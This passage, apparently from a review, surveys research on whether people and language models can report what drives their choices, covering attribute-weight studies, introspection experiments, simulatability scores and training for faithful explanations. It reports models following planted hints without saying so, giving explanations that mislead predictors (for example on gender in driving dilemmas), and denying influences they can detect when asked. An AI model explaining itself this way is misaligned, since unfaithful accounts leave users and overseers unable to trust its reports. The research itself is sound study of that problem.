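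A mention rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 68.3% of the hints it followed and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7%, but Qwen3.5-27B followed twice as many. Multiplying the share of hints each model followed by the share of those it did not mention shows that both models followed a hint without mentioning it on roughly 14% of hinted questions.

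## Comparing stated reasons with the weights behind actual choices

In a hint test, a model's reasoning either mentions the hint or doesn't. But most decisions depend on several things, and people who explain a decision usually say which mattered most. Someone who says "I took the smaller flat because it's near the station" implies that a short walk mattered more than floor space. A single choice is rarely enough to check this, but if the same person chooses between many pairs of flats, researchers can work out how much each feature counted, which psychologists call its *attribute weight*, and compare that with what the person says.

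### How choices reveal weights

Suppose Ana is choosing between flats that differ only in size (40 to 100 square metres) and walking time to the station (0 to 30 minutes). She likes space and dislikes walking. A researcher shows her two pairs of flats.

| Pair | Flat A | Flat B | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 m², 24-minute walk | 55 m², 6-minute walk | B |
| 2 | 91 m², 21-minute walk | 49 m², 6-minute walk | A |

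To compare metres with minutes, the researcher expresses each difference as a share of its range. In the first pair, flat A is larger by 30 of a possible 60 square metres, or 0.5, and flat B is closer by 18 of a possible 30 minutes, or 0.6. Let *s* be the weight Ana gives to size and *w* the weight she gives to a short walk. She chose B, so 0.6*w* must be greater than 0.5*s*, and *s* is less than 1.2*w*. In the second pair, the differences are 0.7 for size and 0.5 for the walk. She chose A, so 0.7*s* must be greater than 0.5*w*, and *s* is more than about 0.71*w*. After two choices, the researcher knows that Ana gives size between about 0.71 and 1.2 times as much weight as the walk. More pairs would narrow the range.

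Now suppose Ana says size mattered four times as much as the walk. With those weights she would have taken flat A in the first pair, so her report doesn't fit her choices.

Real people are less consistent than this, so researchers usually fit a *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability of each choice:

P(Ana chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* × *d*₁ − *w* × *d*₂))

Here *d*₁ is how much larger flat A is and *d*₂ is how much longer its walk is, each as a share of the range. A computer finds the values of *s* and *w* that make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. If both were 4, the formula would put Ana's chance of taking flat A at 40% for the first pair and 69% for the second.

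Researchers usually score a self-report by correlating the weights a person reports with the weights recovered from their choices. With two attributes this correlation can only be 1 or −1, so experiments need more of them. Someone who overstates every weight by the same amount still gets a perfect correlation, because it depends only on the pattern of the weights.

A correct report of one's weights is a causal account, since it implies how the choice would have changed if the options had been different. But researchers can work out the weights from someone's choices only if the attributes vary separately. If a bank's poor applicants nearly all live in the same few postcodes, researchers can't tell from its past decisions whether it was weighing income or postcode. Experimenters avoid this problem by making up options in which the attributes vary separately.

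The weights also don't show how the chooser reached a decision. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) applies the method to Google's Gemini 2.0, which scored how well candidates' profiles matched a hiring brief. A weighted sum of the candidates' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, but the study concludes only that the model behaves "as if" it applied such a sum.

### People choosing homes and films

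Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this approach in five studies with 1,144 American adults. In three, people made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. Two of these used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to completely.

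| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method of choosing correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Many of the best scores were easy to get, because about half of the people choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films relied on a single attribute. Someone who always chose the larger home could score 1 just by saying so. But the table shows that the averages fell only slightly without these people. The averages also changed little when the researchers dropped every attribute that a person claimed to have more or less ignored.

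Morris and colleagues don't explain why people did worse with films. One possibility is that films with good plots also tend to have good dialogue, which would make it harder for people to notice which one influenced them and for researchers to estimate the weights from their choices.

The last row of the table is about how people combined the attributes. Some add up weighted pros and cons, as in Ana's case. Others take shortcuts. They may base the decision on one attribute, treat everything they care about as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. People can combine some of these shortcuts, which gives six possible methods in all. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and asked people which shortcuts they had used. Random guessing would identify the whole method correctly 17% of the time. People did two or three times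 better than that, but most still got some part of it wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from the researchers' procedure, which sometimes misidentified the method even for simulated choosers.

### Could an outsider have guessed?

Nisbett and Wilson held that an accurate self-explanation shows self-observation only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Morris and colleagues recruited 600 observers and analysed the answers of 421. Each watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights and method. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original choosers, a bonus for accurate reports. The observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers' own.

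This comparison is a stricter test than the one in the job-applicant study, where the observers hadn't read the applicant's file. For homes, the observers could infer enough without access to anyone's thoughts to get most of the way to the choosers' accuracy.

The choosers may have been more accurate than the observers for reasons other than introspection. A woman from Manhattan may know from experience that she puts up with small homes, and report a low weight on size for that reason. If such knowledge explained the choosers' advantage, observers from a similar background to their chooser should have guessed better, but similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in observers' accuracy. People with more experience of choosing homes or films also weren't more accurate about their own choices. Morris and colleagues accept that these checks don't rule the explanation out.

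A chooser may also remember thinking "too much traffic" a dozen times. That would be privileged access, since no observer could see those thoughts, and it fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to.

The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Most guessed too low. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the group was almost exactly right in predicting that 36% of people would identify all their shortcuts correctly.

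### Why earlier studies found less self-knowledge

Morris and colleagues think many earlier researchers underestimated people because they assumed everyone adds up weighted pros and cons. Only 40% of the participants in the new studies did so. Suppose Ben picks whichever flat is better on more attributes, and truthfully says he treated every attribute equally. He will sometimes take a flat that is slightly better in three ways over one that is far better in two. If a researcher assumes Ben cares about the size of each difference, the regression may give him uneven weights, and the researcher will then mark his true report as wrong. Earlier studies also tended to use small groups of undergraduates, and didn't give them choices with real consequences.

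Some recent results are less favourable. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose between hypothetical high schools, three at a time, and then to say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each of seven attributes. Across four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those recovered from people's choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The two sets of weights predicted different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions. Parents of high-school-age children did about as well (0.54) as a general sample that included people without children (0.52), so a practical interest in the subject didn't seem to help.

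The studies disagree partly because they measured accuracy differently. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with the nine recovered from that person's choices. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who said they weighted it heavily were the ones who did. If nearly everyone cares more about graduation rates than about other parents' ratings, a person can do well on the first measure, but not the second, by reporting what most people care about. The observer results in the study by Morris and colleagues partly address this concern, because the observers also knew what most people care about and still did worse.

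Estimating weights from only 14 choices per person introduces error, so Cash and Oppenheimer also simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights that real participants had stated. Even with this perfect self-knowledge, the stated and estimated weights correlated at only about 0.77 to 0.79. Real participants fell well short of that. But the simulated people made no errors and always used a weighted sum, so the highest correlation that real people could have reached was probably lower.

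### Language models with invented preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Language models pose an extra problem because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. A model could choose large flats with high ceilings, and say that it values both, without any self-knowledge.

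The researchers avoided this by giving the models random preferences. They made up 100 choosers with familiar names, each shopping for something different, such as Macbeth for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. They gave each chooser random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the item, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 of each chooser's decisions, 5,000 in all, without stating the weights in the training examples.

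Afterwards the models made new decisions on behalf of the same choosers. The weights recovered from these decisions correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without saying which option they would choose. A model therefore couldn't infer the weights by looking back at its own choices.

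| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows the original models' answers to the same questions. Those answers were almost unrelated to the new preferences, so common sense can't explain the accuracy in the second row. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

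For the last row, the researchers trained each model on accurate reports for 50 of the choosers and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The training examples gave the weights the researchers had intended, not the slightly different ones the models ended up using. Those differences probably reflected common-sense preferences, and the researchers didn't want a model to improve merely by learning to report them.

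Fifty examples were enough to make the reports much more accurate. Although GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, the two models reported their weights about equally accurately at each stage. Someone who used only the final versions might take their accurate reports as a sign of general ability, but much of that accuracy came from brief training on this one task.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the human correlation of about 0.80. The figures aren't equivalent, because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while a model's figure pools 500 weights from 100 choosers. The human average also includes the many people who used only one attribute.

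### Did the training carry over?

The researchers also made up 100 new choosers whose preferences the models had not been trained on. When a model picked a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, for example, it could rely only on its own judgment of what he would like. Training on accurate reports about the original choosers raised the correlation between reported and actual weights for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

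These gains are harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because the weights were no longer random. A model could use general knowledge about Jean Valjean both to choose a cereal and to report its weights, so it could give an accurate report by describing what he would want. The training may also have taught the models how to express a preference as a number between −100 and 100. It clearly made the reports more accurate, but the models may not have gotten better at observing themselves. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helped with anything other than attribute weights.

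They also point out that they measured whether models can report what influences them when asked. Most hint tests measure whether models mention an influence without being asked. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, just as a lender might admit to considering postcodes if questioned but never bring them up otherwise.

### Knowing the weights and missing an influence

The two kinds of experiment test different knowledge, which may explain why people's reported weights had correlations of 0.8 with the weights behind their choices, while shoppers missed the effect of position on their choice of stockings. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of nine attributes that they had just seen 100 times, and asked how much each had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson first asked shoppers an open question, and few shoppers would have thought of position as an influence.

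A participant in the home study could have reported all nine weights perfectly without noticing that she shared the shoppers' bias toward the right. The researchers put the two homes on the left or right at random and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. Someone who picked the right-hand home 60% of the time would have stayed in the study, and the questionnaire didn't ask about sides.

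The same goes for the lender who reads an applicant's payslips less generously because of her postcode. He could correctly say that income counts twice as much as existing debt, and he would score highly on a test that covered only those two. A regression can reveal the influence of a factor like the postcode only if someone includes that factor.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about causes that are noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home is both. The new results count against their stronger suggestion that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, at least for choices of this kind. Morris and colleagues warn that their set-up may have made self-knowledge easier, because people choosing a real home don't get a table of nine attributes. Repeated low-stakes choices may also have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to describe.

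They propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of evidence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, so researchers could add such a cue and see whether people's reports change to match. Suppose that highlighting the row about traffic makes people weigh traffic more heavily. A participant might then truthfully say that traffic mattered a great deal to her, without knowing that the highlighting was the reason.

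### Access to the decision or stored facts

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to choose small condos for Macbeth and, separately, to say that Macbeth likes small condos. The report would then be accurate without depending on the decision process. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*. They give the example of a model fine-tuned to take risks. If it has only stored the statement "I am risk-seeking", it will keep saying so even if it stops preferring risks. Similarly, someone who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind may correctly say that he does this without having noticed himself doing it.

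Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is more optimistic. He cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking using only a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's activations. The model could still describe its new tendency, which Lindsey takes as a sign that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. But the vector might have caused both the risky choices and the talk about risk, in which case the model's description still wouldn't depend on its choices.

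Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but note that stored facts could also explain it. They add that the models' access to their weights is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation. Anyone with enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The same is true of the human experiment, where the paid observers did worse than the choosers, but the statistical procedure that set the standard for both groups also used only the choices.

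The weights also describe how a model usually chooses, so a model that correctly reports its weights for choosing condos for Macbeth may still be unable to report what happened during one particular choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups the experiment with studies of whether models can describe patterns in their outputs, which it distinguishes from describing the internal mechanisms that produce them.

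More direct evidence comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who repeated the test on open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change. They trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model on the choices of 100 invented characters. Every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. In a further run with that model, good choices came long before accurate reports:

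| Stage of training | Choices match the intended preferences | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If each example had taught the model a preference and a statement about that preference at the same time, its choices and its reports should have improved together. The delay makes this simple version of the stored-fact explanation less likely, though the model could have formed such statements later. A second family of models, Gemma 4, didn't show the delay. Their reports either improved along with their choices or stayed poor.

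Atkinson and colleagues then looked at where the preferences were stored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A Qwen3 model with 40 layers gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all of them. Training only the later layers never produced accurate reports. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the stack for later layers to put it into words.

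They also compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well for the same character but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that the accurate models partly used the same stored preference for both tasks. If so, damaging that preference should harm the reports as well as the choices, whereas a separately stored statement such as "Macbeth likes small condos" would survive.

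The distinction between access and stored facts is therefore not clear-cut. Fine-tuning has to store a preference somewhere, and a report can depend on that preference without the model observing itself choosing. The evidence is also about groups of models. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a particular model's report comes from the preference that guides its choices.

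A model trained to report its internal states accurately may not base its reports on those states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. The models became accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed the neuron's value directly, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually correlated with it. Including altered values in the training fixed much of the problem.

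The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained had less opportunity to do this with the random preferences, because the question contained no clue about whether Macbeth wanted low ceilings. They had to use something they had learned from his choices. With Jean Valjean's cereal, a model could have used information about the character. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to change the preference inside the model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's report changed too.

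## Whether an explanation lets others predict what the model will do

Estimating how much weight someone gives each attribute takes many similar choices. Most people who ask for an explanation have only one decision and a few sentences explaining it, but they can test those sentences against later decisions. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, she will expect approval once she earns enough, and another refusal if she moves to a different postcode but earns the same. If either expectation is wrong, the explanation misled her about how the lender decides.

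*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer make such predictions correctly. When researchers study language models, the observer is usually a second model, because a large study needs hundreds of thousands of predictions. A typical test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, such as a patient who differs only in age.
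3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and the new case. It predicts what the first model will say about the new case.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the first model's explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows which predictions were right.

The predictor has to anticipate the first model's answers, including its mistakes. It makes one prediction without the explanation because much of what a model does is easy to guess. For example, anyone who knows that heart disease is more common in older people can guess how a change of age might affect the answer. A correct prediction shows that the explanation helped only if the predictor does worse without it.

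Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the comparison into a single score:

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right about 70% of new cases without the explanations and 80% with them. Its accuracy rises by 10 points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Dividing by the possible improvement allows a fair comparison between models that are easy to predict and models that are hard to predict. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points, but it removes half of the remaining errors, so the gain is 50%. A negative gain means that the predictor would have done better without the explanations.

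### Eighteen models and seven kinds of decision

Mayne and colleagues expect newer models to fall for planted hints less and less often, so they wanted a test that would keep working as models improved. They tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families on seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Another three covered whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The last consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual, or 7,000 in all.

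These tests need well-chosen counterfactuals. Some earlier tests changed one detail at a time and produced impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Others strayed so far from the original question that they no longer tested the explanation. A model might answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. For six of the datasets, Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by pairing each case with a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They generated the moral dilemmas separately.

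Explanations from all 18 models made the predictors more accurate. The reduction in errors ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, for instance, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is about 35% fewer errors.

An explanation can help others predict a model's decisions without making those decisions better. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, but its accuracy averaged only 52.6% on the six datasets with known answers. Its explanations could help an observer predict its decisions, including the wrong ones.

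Some of the gain may come from an explanation making the original answer look firm, whatever reasons it gives. When the first model would repeat its answer, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. The explanations cut this error to between 12% and 20%. A predictor could avoid the error completely by always guessing that the answer would stay the same, although it would then miss every real change.

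The score also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five predictors, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. These are gains of about 23% and 34%. The stronger predictor could apparently work out some of what the weaker one had to read in the explanation. A gain of 35% therefore reflects both the model giving the explanation and the predictor using it.

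For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did, although the chain of thought was over five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is because the request for an explanation is specifically for the important factors, which may be hard to pick out of a long chain of thought.

### Where explanations mislead

Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, and all the other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also scored below zero. The datasets differ in difficulty and in how the researchers built the counterfactuals, so the comparison can't show whether the scores differ because models are less honest about ethics than about medicine.

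In one dilemma, two models gave explanations that would mislead anyone using them to predict the models' next choice. A self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that swerving would take an active manoeuvre and create a new hazard, and that keeping course is generally preferable. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a "principle of not taking active measures" that directly harm others. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve, which broke the rule they had just given and again killed the men.

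Neither explanation mentioned gender, so a reader who believed either one would have made the wrong prediction. But each model answered each version only once, and a single change in its answer is weak evidence that gender determined the answer. The same limitation applies to the applicants' religion in the loan experiment.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B among the ten models for which they list it. These figures include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so they probably overstate how often the explanation caused the error. The rate is still high for anyone who relies on a single explanation, such as a patient, because they can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

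In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in race, sex or age, even though models might be expected to mislead most about traits they have learned not to mention, such as race. They were 1.6 times as common when the cases differed in education. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting relevant considerations into words, and weren't hiding social bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because if a change of race seldom changes the answer, leaving race out of the explanation will seldom mislead anyone, and the few cases where it does will hardly affect the average.

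Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive and didn't mention her race or marital status. But it made the opposite prediction about a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education. Because race and marital status both differed, the pair doesn't show which of them changed the prediction.

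An honest explanation can also do badly on this test. In a dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, and only because the instructions forced it to choose. That report may have been accurate, but if the choice was arbitrary, no explanation could help a predictor guess the model's next choice.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

If almost any sensible explanation helps a predictor, the gains are weak evidence that models know their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question. They left out predictors from the same family as whichever model wrote the explanation. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

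| Family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(The differences don't always match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models did, and the margins are too consistent to put down to chance. But the margins are small, with other models' explanations providing 88% to 95% of the benefit. Because predictors started at around 70% accuracy, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in the gain amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in every 100 or 200.

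The averages don't show that in some cases the predictors' success depended entirely on which model had written the explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Claude emphasised that her salary was low and her position junior for her age and degree. In the counterfactual version, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors anticipated each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

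This is some evidence of privileged access, but the test is easier to pass than the one Nisbett and Wilson had in mind. Each borrowed explanation was another model's account of its own answer, written without any information about how the first model behaves. The paid observers in the study of people choosing homes, by contrast, had watched the chooser's decisions. A model given GPT-5.2's past predictions might well have detected how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to recent hiring.

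A model could also have an advantage over outsiders for several reasons. It might observe part of how it reached the answer. It might draw on its own chain of thought, which the other models never saw, but the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. An even simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 uses the same assumption, that new employees often leave, both when it predicts and when it explains. Its explanation would then fit its later answers without any introspection.

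### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provided an outsider who had studied the model. The researchers asked models questions about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model might see the start of a number sequence and have to say whether the number it would give next is odd or even, or see a business decision and say whether it would choose the more profitable option. The researchers then gave the model the original task in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was right. They didn't let the model write out any reasoning before answering.

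At first the models did about as well at this as someone who always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that were not in this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples as the first model had. If the first model were only learning patterns from the examples, a more capable model should have learned them at least as well. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted it. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour by further training, without telling it about the change. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour,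 which would be unlikely if it had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

The advantage is much larger than the one for explanations, but the two scores measure different things and come from different tasks. To predict whether its answer would be odd, a model could do much of the computation that would produce the answer and then check the number. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism but didn't test for it. A person can do something similar by imagining two flats and noticing which one appeals to her. She would predict her choice well but might not know that the smell of fresh paint was the reason for it.

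The models failed when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and most explanations that matter to users are about long answers. The training also didn't carry over to related tasks, such as a model coordinating with copies of itself.

### Training for faithful explanations

Developers could use a test like this as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so with four models of up to 235 billion parameters. They rewarded a model when a predictor could use its chain of thought to predict its answer to a second version of the question. If the reasoning misled the predictor, the model rewrote it until it no longer did, and then trained on the rewritten text. A model could still defer to a Stanford professor as long as it said so in its reasoning, because the training didn't discourage any particular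 influence. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, had trained GPT-3.5 to be harder to sway.

When the two versions of a question differed by a planted cue, the training raised the predictor's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the predictor detected that a cue had changed the answer and how often it avoided a false alarm. When another model wrote the second version more freely, for example by asking about the least likely option instead of the most likely, accuracy rose by only 2 points. A plausible reason is that a model can account for a planted cue by adding one sentence about the professor, but one sentence can't help a reader predict the answers to every related question. The improvement didn't extend to cues against an answer.

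In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used a more direct reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the answer had changed, and for leaving it out if the answer had not. In their example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly".

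They scored two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, by the correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The scores started near zero and rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen after training on inserted words. The models also did well on new sets of questions, but they did not learn to disclose influences in general. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.18 when the influence was a user's opinion, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer.

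The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words. But they still left the influence out of their explanations, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. Evidently a model can detect an influence when asked about it and still deny it in its explanation. A model's failure to mention a cause is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about that cause.

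Two problems make the results of the reward training harder to interpret. The researchers used the models' behaviour before training to determine which insertions mattered. Training may have changed that behaviour, so some of the improvement could come from the decisions shifting to fit the explanations. The models also learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of naming a wrong cause but gives the reader less information.

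Ordinary training may also make explanations more useful to predictors. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of the Olmo 3 model saved at successive stages of training. The explanations didn't become more useful while the model was learning from raw text, but they improved overall during the later stages that turned it into an assistant. The pressure to sound convincing in those stages evidently didn't stop the explanations from becoming more informative, at least in this family of models.

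### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Most users want to know whether to accept the answer a model has just given, not to predict its next one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students that tested whether explanations help with that decision.

In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a coloured map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system's answer.

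| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation too | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the reverse.

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues split 100 people into five groups. One group worked alone, and the others saw AI answers that were right on six puzzles out of ten. The researchers measured error recovery, which is how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. People who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the errors, while those who instead saw the probability the system gave each option recovered from 37.5%.

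The first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and presented such results as a general danger of fluent explanations, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The August revision toned this down. Its analysis gives a p-value of 0.055 for the differences in error recovery, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Differences at least this large would turn up about 5.5% of the time if the type of support made no difference. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated a small one. The two groups also received answers from different AI systems, so they weren't necessarily dealing with the same mistakes. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups that had help.

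The third experiment suggests the opposite. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Correct answers | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

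People who read the language model's explanations did much better than the other groups and were the only ones to beat the AI. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems because a reader can check a claim about an argument directly against the passage, but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The task, the model and the style of explanation all changed between experiments, so the researchers can't say which mattered.

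Other experiments suggest that explanations often persuade people without helping them judge a model's answers better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result from a study of people who screened entries to a competition for social projects. A model's recommendations improved their decisions when given without explanations. When explanations were added, people followed the recommendations more closely, but their decisions did not improve in the same way.

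None of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful, and the explanations that helped didn't have to be. An explanation of an answer to a logic question works as a justification, so it helps if its argument is sound, or unsound in a way the reader can spot, even if the model chose the answer for other reasons. A faithful explanation might be less useful here. "I chose B because B is often right in questions like this" would help an observer predict the model, but it wouldn't help a student find the flaw in an argument.

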